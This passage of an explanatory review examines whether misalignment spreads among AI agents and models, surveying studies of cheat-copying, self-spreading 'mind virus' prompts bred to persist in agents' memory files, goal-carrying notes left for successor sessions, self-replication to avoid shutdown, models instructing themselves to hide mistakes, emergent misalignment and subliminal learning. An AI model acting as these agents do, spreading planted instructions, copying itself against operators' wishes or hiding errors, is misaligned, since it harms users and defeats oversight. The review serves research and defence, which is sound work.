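Temporary pressure could have a lasting effect. In the gender experiment, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a population of 50 Gemma agents, then removed them, and the population kept its new opinion. When the topic was energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues report that in some cases fewer than 10% are enough.

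"Misalignment" in their title means that a group has settled on an opinion that goes against its usual preference. By that definition, a population of cat-lovers that ends up favouring dogs is misaligned, even though no developer or user would object. The set-up also encourages conformity, because an agent's only evidence is a list of other agents' opinions. The spread is a complex contagion, since one dissenter has little influence but a large enough majority has a great deal. By contrast, one accepted cheat in Vaid's planted records was usually enough to influence an agent.

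Group size also matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes a simple coordination game in which groups of agents developed biases that single agents didn't have. The effect didn't grow in proportion to the number of agents, so a test on a few agents may not predict how hundreds will behave.

### Different kinds of spread, different rankings

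These studies use similar words for quite different events.

| Study | What agents were exposed to | What counted as spread | Could it travel onward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaid | Another agent's cheating code | Code that broke the rule to pass the faulty test | Yes, in the networks |
| Hu and colleagues | A trained cheater's programs | A program with a trick that fooled the flawed test | Yes, in the chains |
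| Okamoto and colleagues | News of a peer's fine or escape | Choosing a certified or uncertified supplier | No |
| *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* | An unfinished harmful job | Taking the forbidden action | No |
| Chang and colleagues | Games against other agents | Different answers to a questionnaire | Not measured |
| De Marzo and colleagues | A list of opinions | Choosing the majority's opinion | Yes |

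Models also rank differently from one study to another. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats readily and GPT-5.5 hardly ever did so at the first attempt. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 refused every time. The studies tested different versions, and versions from one company can vary widely. Claude Opus 5, which came between the two Claude models, copied the configuration trick in 17% of its programs, compared with 85% for Opus 4.7.

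The kind of cheat probably matters too. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against special-casing the tests, whereas Hu and colleagues' most successful trick looked like routine testing equipment. Hu and colleagues also point out that a model may fail to copy a trick because it can't make the trick work. That explanation is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test and reported it.

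GPT-OSS-120B seems to resist other agents' bad examples in most of these studies. It was among the most compliant purchasing assistants, its traits changed little when a malicious player joined the game, and it copied a trained cheater's tricks in about 1% of programs or fewer. But it can still obey instructions that an attacker hides in a document. The attack of this kind in *Share-Borne AI Virus* started above the epidemic threshold among agents running the model.

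## Is an AI agent that passes on instructions, or copies itself, a virus?

Fred Cohen defined a computer virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a copy of itself. A text that gets AI agents to copy it into their own instructions comes close to meeting that definition. People also use the term "AI virus" for program code that uses a language model to break into machines, and for a model that copies its own weights, but these fit the definition less well.

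| What gets copied | What does the copying | What changes at the other end | Is it a virus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | The code itself | A new program runs on the machine | No, it is a worm |
| Text that asks its reader to pass it on | The agent that reads it | The agent's instruction or memory files | Yes, if those files count as programs |
| A model's weights | An agent running on those weights | A second copy of the model runs somewhere | No, because the copy modifies no other program |

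*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that spreads as program code and uses a language model to examine each machine and choose a way in. WannaCry, by contrast, exploited the same weakness on every machine, so people could stop it by patching that weakness. Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* reports that the new worm copied itself across about 62% of a simulated company network of 33 devices in a week. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, building such a worm still takes technical expertise. The language model is part of the worm, which infects ordinary devices that needn't run any AI. The worm is a more flexible version of Morris's program and has little to do with misbehaviour passing between agents.

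Text is a closer match for a virus because some of an agent's files work much like programs. An OpenClaw agent's SOUL.md file becomes part of its system prompt in every session, so text in that file can direct what the agent does next. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with a self-spreading text stored in SOUL.md infected 55% of the agents they met. Agents that had stored it in another file infected 17%, mostly because they overlooked or dismissed it in their next session and never tried to pass it on.

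*From Text to Life* (2024) distinguishes a system that copies itself from one that copies some of its outputs or behaviours. An agent that copies its weights is itself reproducing, while one that passes on a text is the text's host.

### From automatic copying to persuasion

In 2024, three groups showed that text or images could spread between language models. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, named after the 1988 computer worm. Its self-replicating prompts passed between AI email assistants, stealing data and sending spam, as *The rise of Moltbook* recounts. In Agent Smith, Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that could process images. One altered image in a single agent's memory was enough to make almost all of them ignore their safety training. Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's Prompt Infection spread through teams of agents even when the agents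 didn't share all their messages.

Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the software did the copying in these attacks, because the agents' shared memory stored incoming text and images unchanged. The attacks therefore didn't need to convince any agent. Later experiments depended more on the agents' behaviour. AgentWorm attacked agents that keep their configuration between sessions, and *Mind Viruses* used ordinary messages that an agent could read, discuss and reject.

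### Whales and AI supremacy in a coding team

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested four kinds of idea on their six-agent coding team. Two, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were benign. The other two were the global dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over humans. To develop the texts that started each outbreak, the researchers had a language model write variants, then based the next round on those that spread best.

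Near the end of each run, the agents received a message that their contexts were about to disappear and had one last turn to record what was important to them in their memory files. A file was scored as infected only if it clearly advocated the idea.

The benign ideas spread among agents running almost every model, but whether the harmful ones spread depended more on the model. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

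In one run, agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 started a project to translate whale calls. They wrote code for it and planned to contact whale researchers, but had no email. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy abandoned their assigned work and discussed "purging" teammates that hadn't joined. Their actions were generally milder than their language. They often wrote files to help the idea survive, but an agent sent commands to the cloud service that hosted it in only 1 of 20 runs.

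Agents that accepted an idea also often failed to recruit others. Infection rates were therefore low in runs where the first infected agent could message only one teammate, which could message everyone else.

### Ten hops with a wiped context

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether an idea could spread further through a chain of short meetings. Two agents, each with its own files, could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then wiped both agents' contexts, so an idea could persist only in the files. Each newly infected agent then met agents that had never encountered the idea.

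The share of meetings that led to an infection at each step, or hop, estimates the infection probability p. An outbreak grows if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, that is, if R0 is above 1. If p is 55%, two meetings per agent are enough.

When the researchers followed ideologies over ten hops, they measured spread and content separately. They counted an agent as infected if its files contained anything likely to be passed on, even if the original ideology was gone. They then used test questions to measure how much of the ideology remained. For example, when asked for tips on shutting down a fleet of outdated AI agents, an agent that had adopted the AI welfare idea replied that it was the wrong mind to ask.

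Some messages spread just as well at the tenth hop as at the start, although their ideology had faded. A call to defend the rights of AI systems became a general appeal to treat the next mind as real. A message about American dominance began as a claim that agents depend on American technology and ended as a note about the Linux system they were running on. A message about AI supremacy became an offer to write monitoring scripts.

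Papadopoulos and colleagues say these changes happened because each agent put the message in its own words, and many merged it with the default SOUL.md, which tells agents to be helpful. Breeding eventually produced texts that avoided the problem because they included an instruction to copy them word for word. The researchers compare these texts to quines, programs that output their own source code.

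The researchers also bred four texts that carried instructions for agents to act on, ranging from creating an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. All four spread at fairly steady rates among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A fifth, meant to make agents leak secrets, had some success with Gemini 3 Flash but never spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

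Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the texts completely. Even when the researchers planted one in an agent's SOUL.md, the agent deleted it and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, but in the chain it was about as susceptible to the action texts as Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither a model's general ability nor its resistance to one kind of content is therefore a good guide to whether it will resist another kind.

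Agents with no task and an empty SOUL.md were the easiest to infect. Coding tasks reduced spread, mainly because they distracted infected agents from passing the text on. Agents that believed they were on a social network trusted the messages less.

### Why a warning works so well

The researchers made agents almost entirely resistant with a brief warning that described mind viruses and included an instruction not to comply with any request to do something and pass it on. They then tried to evolve texts that could overcome the warning, testing more than 150 on Claude Haiku 4.5 over 15 generations, but none spread beyond one hop. In many meetings, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the text from its SOUL.md.

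The warning works because all these texts relied on an explicit request to pass them on. A subtler text might spread without a request that the agent can notice and refuse. In *Thought Virus* (2026), Moritz Weckbecker and colleagues shifted agents' preferences for particular animals through conversations that looked harmless.

Outside the laboratory, Papadopoulos and colleagues found little sign of agents infecting one another. They searched 1.4 million Moltbook posts and discarded half because they belonged to a spam campaign. The rest included about 2,000 apparent attempts to start a mind virus, by about 400 authors. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting at the same regular intervals wrote most of the messages. A few other agents followed the instruction to repost, but activity soon died out when the seven stopped. One partial exception was a mock religion that kept going slightly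 longer, perhaps because human users had taken an interest in it.

They conclude that mind viruses are "a real but currently limited risk". Breeding one is expensive and often fails, and an attacker usually has easier options. Compromising one agent in a coding team may give access to the machine the whole team shares, and on a social network an attacker can just post spam. A mind virus would be more useful inside a company where outsiders can reach the agent with valuable permissions only through several other agents. It would also be hard to remove, since any infected agent that escaped a reset could reinfect the others.

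This verdict seems reasonable, although the experiments could overstate or understate the risk of spread. They mostly used two fairly susceptible models and gave agents little else to do, which makes spread easier. But the researchers didn't use known techniques for overcoming a model's safety training, which a real attacker might use.

### The viral persona

Many of the bred texts sound alike, whatever idea they carry. They are about consciousness and surviving erasure, or resonance, echoes and mirrors, or nodes in a network that is about to converge. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this style a "viral persona", and it resembles some of the chatbot personas that human users have spread. An obvious explanation is that the style evolved because it helps a text spread.

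To test this, the researchers asked the model that had written the variants to write new texts, and examined them without any selection. Consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of the new texts and 99% of the successful bred ones. Resonance appeared in 29% of the new texts and 22% of the successful bred ones. Selection had hardly changed either figure, so the themes mostly came from the model. Most of the other models they tried also used these themes. When the researchers removed phrases from the request that might have suggested consciousness or persistence, the share of texts with either theme fell to 53%, so the wording was partly responsible.

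The style seems to help somewhat. When a model rewrote texts without it, they spread less well on average, especially the harmful ones, but some texts without it spread well.

The researchers also found a pattern in the internal activity of two models that corresponded to the style. Strengthening it made the models more likely to message other agents about a belief or passion they had been given. Style alone may not explain this effect, since the texts used to find the pattern may also have contained stronger encouragement to spread.

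### Copied or reconstructed?

Breeding a mind virus shows that one can exist, but not that one would arise without help, just as the existence of greyhounds doesn't show that they would have evolved without dog breeders. The breeding also used a language model to try to improve each text, whereas biological mutations are undirected.

The host can also understand a mind virus and refuse it, as the warned agents did. In this respect a mind virus is more like a chain letter than a disease, because a chain letter spreads only if its readers decide to copy it.

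The best-known account of ideas as things that copy themselves is Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). It introduced the meme, a unit of culture such as a tune or a catchphrase that spreads from brain to brain by imitation. Memes compete, and a meme can spread without being true or useful to the people who carry it. In a later essay, *Viruses of the Mind*, Dawkins argued that viruses thrive where something copies information accurately and obeys the instructions it contains, as computers do. AI agents can copy text perfectly, but they are selective about which instructions they obey.

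The anthropologist Dan Sperber thought copying was the wrong model for most of culture. In *Explaining Culture* (1996), he argued that people reconstruct an idea from what they hear and what they already know, and usually change it in the process. Ideas stay recognisable because human minds tend to change them in similar ways, so different versions end up close to the same few forms, which he called attractors.

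Sperber later added that in true copying, the original must supply the information that makes the new thing resemble it. Contagious laughter fails this test because people don't learn how to laugh from the laugh that set them off.

Both accounts fit parts of *Mind Viruses*. Texts that agents copied word for word behaved like Dawkins's memes, while the reworded ideologies behaved more as Sperber would expect. The reworded messages tended to become milder and closer to the helpful default instructions, whereas random errors would have changed them in all directions. The researchers call this "mutational drift", a slightly misleading name because drift in biology is random.

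The viral persona may fail Sperber's test for copying. An infected agent that starts writing about resonance may have taken the theme from the message it received, or the message may only have triggered a habit the agent already had from training. In the second case, the two agents could sound alike because their training was similar, even though one did infect the other.

Rewording also makes the reproduction number harder to interpret. Counting infections at the tenth hop would make it seem that AI supremacy was still spreading at full strength, although by then the agents were mostly passing on a habit of keeping files.

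### Notes left for a successor

A misaligned goal can also outlast the agent that holds it without spreading from agent to agent. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent that can't act on such a goal will write it into memory for a later agent to carry out.

Each test had two sessions. In the first, the system prompt gave the agent a misaligned goal, but the agent lacked something it needed, such as a permission. In the second, a new agent with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task loaded the same memory, and the harmful action was now possible. A run counted as a success only if the first agent wrote the goal down and the second carried it out.

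In one scenario, the first agent regarded a folder of team documents as a security risk but had no tool for deleting it, so it left a note. The second agent, whose only task was to save some code changes, read the note and deleted the folder, the team's only copy of the documents.

When the first agent's prompt stated the goal outright, an average of 58% of runs succeeded across ten models, with a range from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt described only what the agent valued, the average was 18%, with a range from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No run succeeded when the first agent had a neutral prompt.

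These figures don't measure how often agents would do this in ordinary use. The researchers induced the misalignment in every case and used the most effective prompt that an automated search found for each model and scenario.

This is closer to inheritance than to contagion. The goal passes from an earlier session to a later one through shared memory, and the later agent trusts the note as part of its own past, so no other agent has to persuade it. The note also contains an instruction to act, not to copy the note, so an agent can obey it and do serious harm without exposing any other agent. R0 would therefore be a poor measure of this danger. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since some infections also pass from mother to child.

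Inherited goals could last a long time. In ten combinations of model and scenario, Das and colleagues ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the one that could act. The memory grew substantially in eight of these, and in five of those eight the goal stayed about as effective as at the start. But the agents in between could add notes and not delete them, so the text was certain to survive. In two of the three cases where the goal lost its effect, one of the agents in between had flagged the note as suspicious.

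Goals could also pass between different models. In a scenario where the agent was meant to copy itself to an outside computer, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on its own notes in 1 of 8 runs and on notes from the weaker GPT-5 Mini in 5 of 8.

A warning about self-spreading ideas would probably help less here, because the note doesn't need to contain an instruction to pass anything on. The researchers tested two other defences on the same 156 combinations of model and scenario. A language model that checked each note before storage reduced the success rate from 71% to 34%. It was better at catching openly harmful notes than notes that resembled routine policy. Removing the memory tools reduced the rate to 11%. Most of the first agents then wrote the goal into an ordinary file, but the later agents often didn't find it.

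OpenAI has reported similar notes that appeared unexpectedly during training and evaluation. When a long task fills a model's context, the model can write a summary and continue from that. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), an unreleased research model added unrelated instructions to 27 such summaries, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints. NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) quotes an instruction from one of them to be "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". During training, many instances of GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote summaries with instructions to hide mistakes from the user. In these cases a model left instructions for itself, but the number of affected summaries doesn't show how often it followed them.

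### Models that copy their own weights

An agent that copies its own weights reproduces more literally than one that passes on instructions. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) defines self-replication as an AI system creating a separate, running copy of itself on a device it can access. The copy must work as well as the original, so it could also copy itself.

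WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports on experiments by Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University, and colleagues. In one, 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Pan also found that, with a little prompting, models would break into remote computers and copy themselves there to gain resources. These results are good evidence that some models can copy themselves, but weaker evidence that models are inclined to, since a prompt about avoiding death strongly suggests making a copy.

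*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a way to test whether AI agents are inclined to copy themselves. The agents do ordinary jobs, such as balancing the load on a set of servers, in a realistic imitation of a company's systems, and the test records whether they decide to create replicas. A replica alone doesn't show misalignment, because starting another copy is sometimes the right way to handle a heavy load. The copying is misaligned only if it goes against what the operator wants, and nothing in the reproduction of a biological virus corresponds to that.

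A copied weight file is identical to the original. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that reproduces this way can't evolve because selection has no variation to act on. If the original and the copy later misbehave in the same way, their shared weights are a common cause.

Hintze also built tiny language models that reproduce less exactly. Each one produces a text that serves as both the program and the training data for its offspring, so errors in the text become mutations. In the first lineage, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring in each generation were exact copies, and the rest failed to reproduce because almost any error stops a program from working. When Hintze added comments, which don't affect how the program runs, an error in one of them passed to later generations.

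Selection tends to favour accurate copying, and a language model, unlike an organism, can reduce its copying errors to zero and then stop evolving. Hintze considers it technically and economically infeasible for now for large models to reproduce by teaching an offspring. Current large models also take so much computing power to store and run that it would be easy to detect one spreading secretly, although better hardware and algorithms may change that.

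## Does training pass misalignment on like an infection?

Training changes a model's weights, so a fault acquired in training persists in every later session and every copy. A message from another agent affects a model only while it stays in a context or a file. People have used disease metaphors for a narrow fault that changes the rest of a model's behaviour, a trait that passes between models through strings of numbers, and the decline of models trained on other models' output.

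### From insecure code to general malice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world.

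About 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had picked because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing the insecure code, as well as on the code itself.

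*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

In their explanation, a model that learns to predict human writing also learns to imitate many characters, or personas, including villains and sarcastic advisers. Training on bad advice strengthens anything in the model that makes bad advice more likely, including these unpleasant characters. The characters have many other habits, so the model's behaviour also changes well outside the subject of the training.

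To test this, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern that had grown stronger was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in an ordinary GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four open-weight models. A search of a million web documents for their likely origin returned stories about villains and domination.

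### Did anything get in from outside?

The bad examples count as exposure and the changed behaviour as adoption, but a model that becomes misaligned this way doesn't expose any other model. Sperber's test for copying also counts against the infection metaphor. It requires the original to supply the information that makes the new thing resemble it, and a security flaw in a Python program contains no information about taking over the world.

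Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, so the feedback contains no descriptions of villains. They suggest that the training activated something already in the model. This is more like shingles, in which a virus left over from childhood chickenpox becomes active again, than like catching a cold. That comparison is still strained, because the model learned about villains from ordinary fiction, alongside nearly everything else it learned.

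The amount of bad data matters, as it does with a poison. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure.

### How robust is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models, training one version of each on secure code and another on insecure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure-code version was significantly worse, since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both of their training runs.

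The misalignment also appeared late, after the models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore call it an avoidable artefact of training for too long.

That may be too reassuring. Somebody has to know when to stop, and the test they used measures only behaviour, so a model can pass it after it has begun to change internally. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona grew noticeably stronger when just 5% of the data was bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

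*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to apparently trivial features of the training data. In its first experiments, a handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this depended on the length of the answers. When the lengths were made equal, the researchers could push models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour, which suggests that a cured model gains no immunity. The findings are also a reason for caution about a quick cure reported by Wang and colleagues, in which 120 examples of secure code reduced a model's misalignment to 0.1%.

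### Learning to love cats from numbers

Subliminal learning is a better candidate for infection because it involves two models. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, used the same basic procedure:

1. Instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. Ask it to continue short sequences of numbers.
3. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
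4. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

After training on 25,800 sequences with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), one student named the cat 87% of the time. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a number called the rank, which was 1 here. Another student, trained on the same data by adjusting all the weights, named the cat 3% of the time.

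Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way as a fondness for cats. Skills can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters by training on text from a teacher that was good at it. In the strongest case, its accuracy reached about 60%, compared with 27% for a student whose teacher had no special training.

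In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect was a fragile by-product of one training method, LoRA. In their experiments it was usually strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context: one student model, trained with the Qwen models' default opening instruction, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that instruction and 13% without it.

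Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison but chose the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, separately for each rank. The peak at intermediate ranks disappeared, and the effect became weaker as the rank rose. Training all the weights could also transmit the trait, though it needed far more data, so the effect is not just an artefact of LoRA. Its size depends heavily on how the student is trained. Penalties that keep the student close to its original weights, an obvious precaution, made it acquire the trait more strongly.

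### Why the student needs the right ancestor

The usual explanation starts from the fact that a model uses many of the same weights for different tasks. Changing its taste in animals therefore also changes its choice of numbers very slightly. The argument has five steps:

1. The teacher and the student start with identical weights.
2. The teacher's weights move a small distance, Δ, in a direction that strengthens the trait.
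3. This also shifts the teacher's number outputs by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight.
4. The student trains to match the shifted outputs. Its first training step moves its weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped.
5. The overlap between the two moves is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ, which is the squared length of JΔ. A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the trait left the numbers unchanged.

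For example, suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. The strength of the trait is a, and the number output is a + b. Teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. The teacher's a is then raised to 1, which raises its number output to 1. The student is trained only on that output, and training raises its a and b equally until they add up to 1. The student ends with a = 0.5, half the teacher's trait, although its training data contained no mention of the trait.

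Suppose a different student calculates its number output as b − a. To reach the same output of 1, training raises b to 0.5 and lowers a to −0.5, so the trait becomes weaker. The same numbers have the intended effect only on a student built like the teacher.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the mathematical guarantee covers only small changes near the shared starting point, whereas real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the argument holds in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the network three extra, meaningless outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student then learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

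The student recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each training step that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the meaningless outputs just as well. That part was tiny, because the steps were on average almost at right angles to the direction that improved digit recognition, but it added up over many steps.

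### How close must the relationship be?

In *Beyond Owls*, the letter-counting skill didn't pass to a student from a different model family, which scored 9.5% compared with 9.3% for a control student. Direct training raised the first student's score to 81%, so it was able to learn the skill.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for weaker effects between models that differed in specific ways. A language model starts with random weights and is then trained on a large body of text, so two models can share their starting weights, their training text, both or neither. The researchers counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, then measured how much stronger those students' preference was than that of their matched controls.

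| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same first weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different first weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: different first weights and text | 37% | 2.5 points |

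A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The last column understates the gap because it leaves out students that failed to beat the controls, and unrelated pairs had many more of these.

Some of the signal may be simpler than the theory suggests. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number appeared. The random numbers retained 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

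Ancestry also mattered less when the student received more information from the teacher. In another experiment, students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word, and identical pairs had no consistent advantage. These include probabilities for animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely words, leaving animal names out of the training signal greatly reduced the effect.

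Something does pass from teacher to student in these experiments, since students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher don't acquire the preference. When many copies of one model fail together, their shared weights are usually an alternative explanation to transmission, but here they make transmission possible. A "susceptible host" is mostly a close relative of the source. This makes the process more like an organ transplant, which depends on a match between donor and recipient, than like influenza.

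A developer could therefore avoid most of this risk by using a teacher from an unrelated family. This precaution is weaker when the teacher writes ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues discuss a related effect, phantom transfer, which does cross between families. Researchers attribute it to faint hints of the preference that remain in the text after filtering, and people can often find these hints by reading the text. The student would then be learning from the text's content in the ordinary way, rather than from a hidden signal that only models in the same family can pick up.

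### The same trick between agents

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked whether a similar hidden bias could pass through conversation while every agent's weights stayed fixed. They gave the first of six agents a preference for a number that its model associated with a particular animal. The agents then talked in a chain, and the researchers excluded the few conversations that named the animal.

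Agents further along the chain still chose the animal more often than usual. Part of the increase came from having a conversation about any number at all, so the researchers also ran the chain with random numbers. Compared with those runs, the bias was detectable for nearly every animal in the first three agents, but for only three of the ten animals in the sixth agent.

An infected person makes new virus, so the tenth case in a chain can be as severe as the first. The agents' bias, however, generally weakened as it passed from one agent to the next. Its spread also probably depends on the agents' models sharing a common origin, because the links between numbers and animals differ from model to model.

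The evidence that misalignment spreads is much weaker. *Thought Virus* compared numbers that made the first agent more truthful with numbers that made it less truthful. Later agents' accuracy on a truthfulness test differed by at most 1.5 percentage points, while openly instructing an agent to be misaligned lowered its accuracy by about 15 points. The preprint's subtitle used the phrase "viral misalignment", but the conference version refers to "spreading subliminal biases", which describes the results better.

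### Models that feed on their own output

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety in models that train on text or images made by earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed the effect in language models. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues found it in image generators and named it Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD. The name is an analogy with mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. "Autophagy" means eating oneself, but the term is slightly unfortunate because in biology it refers to a healthy process by which cells recycle their own parts.

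Sampling is part of the cause. Suppose one text in 1,000 is a sonnet, and each new model learns from 2,000 texts written by the previous one. The chance that those 2,000 include no sonnets is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. A model that never sees a sonnet will probably not write any, so its successor won't see one either. Rare kinds of text disappear one after another without any pathogen, much as rare genes disappear by chance from a small, isolated population.

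Most studies follow a single line of models. Xiangyu Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, instead treats the spread of synthetic data as an epidemic in two populations, models and collections of training data. Contaminated data "infect" the models that train on them, and those models publish text that contaminates more data. Filtering a collection or retraining a model counts as recovery. The reproduction number is

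R0 = √[β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M))]

Here β is the rate of infection, γ the rate of recovery and μ the rate at which old data or models go out of use. D stands for data and M for models. The square root is there because a full cycle takes two steps, from data to model and back to data.

Under the paper's middle set of assumptions, R0 is √[0.216 × 0.340 / (0.119 × 0.090)] = 2.62. The optimistic assumptions give 1.10 and the pessimistic ones 6.63. The paper describes these as illustrative scenarios, not measurements. For example, the recovery rate for data is a rough figure for the accuracy of AI-text detectors multiplied by a guess at how many platforms use them.

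A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as infected. A person either carries a virus or doesn't, but a collection of text can contain any proportion of synthetic material. The paper counts a collection as infected above a chosen threshold and admits that this is a simplification. If the threshold were 30%, a collection with 29% synthetic text would be healthy and one with 31% would be infected, although the difference would hardly affect a model trained on either. The paper notes that the threshold doesn't appear in the formula for R0, but changing the threshold would change the measured rate at which collections become infected, and therefore R0.

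The paper's experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, depend less on the metaphor. Each generation of the model trained on 2,000 texts, some real and some written by the previous generation. The test was perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text.

| Synthetic share of the training texts | Perplexity at the start | After seven further generations |
|---|---|---|
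| None | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Half | 33.5 | 35.9 |
| Three-quarters | 33.5 | 38.6 |
| All | 33.5 | 126.9 |

Making even a quarter of the training text real prevented most of the damage. In the sonnet example, fresh real texts give each generation another chance to see a sonnet, so a loss needn't be permanent. Using five models instead of one to write the synthetic text helped only slightly when there was no real text, and made no detectable difference when half the text was real.

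Diluting the bad data works here, as it does for a contaminated water supply, but dilution wouldn't cure a patient with a virus. "Contamination" is therefore a better word for the problem than "infection", although these results come from one small model and other researchers disagree about how much real data is enough.

### Are the remedies vaccines?

Inoculation prompting, which Daniel Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to stop a model from learning a bad habit from flawed training data. The trainer adds an instruction to behave badly, such as "You write insecure code", to each training example. The insecure answer then follows the instruction, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The instruction is absent in ordinary use. This resembles the educational framing in Betley's experiment, which also gave the model an innocent reason to write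 insecure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but that suitable prompts could bring much of it back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites separate experiments in which the method made two of six models more willing to obey explicit requests for the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. It also cites a study which found that three mitigations used in practice reduced misalignment but made some of it appear only in response to triggers, including harmless-looking prompts.

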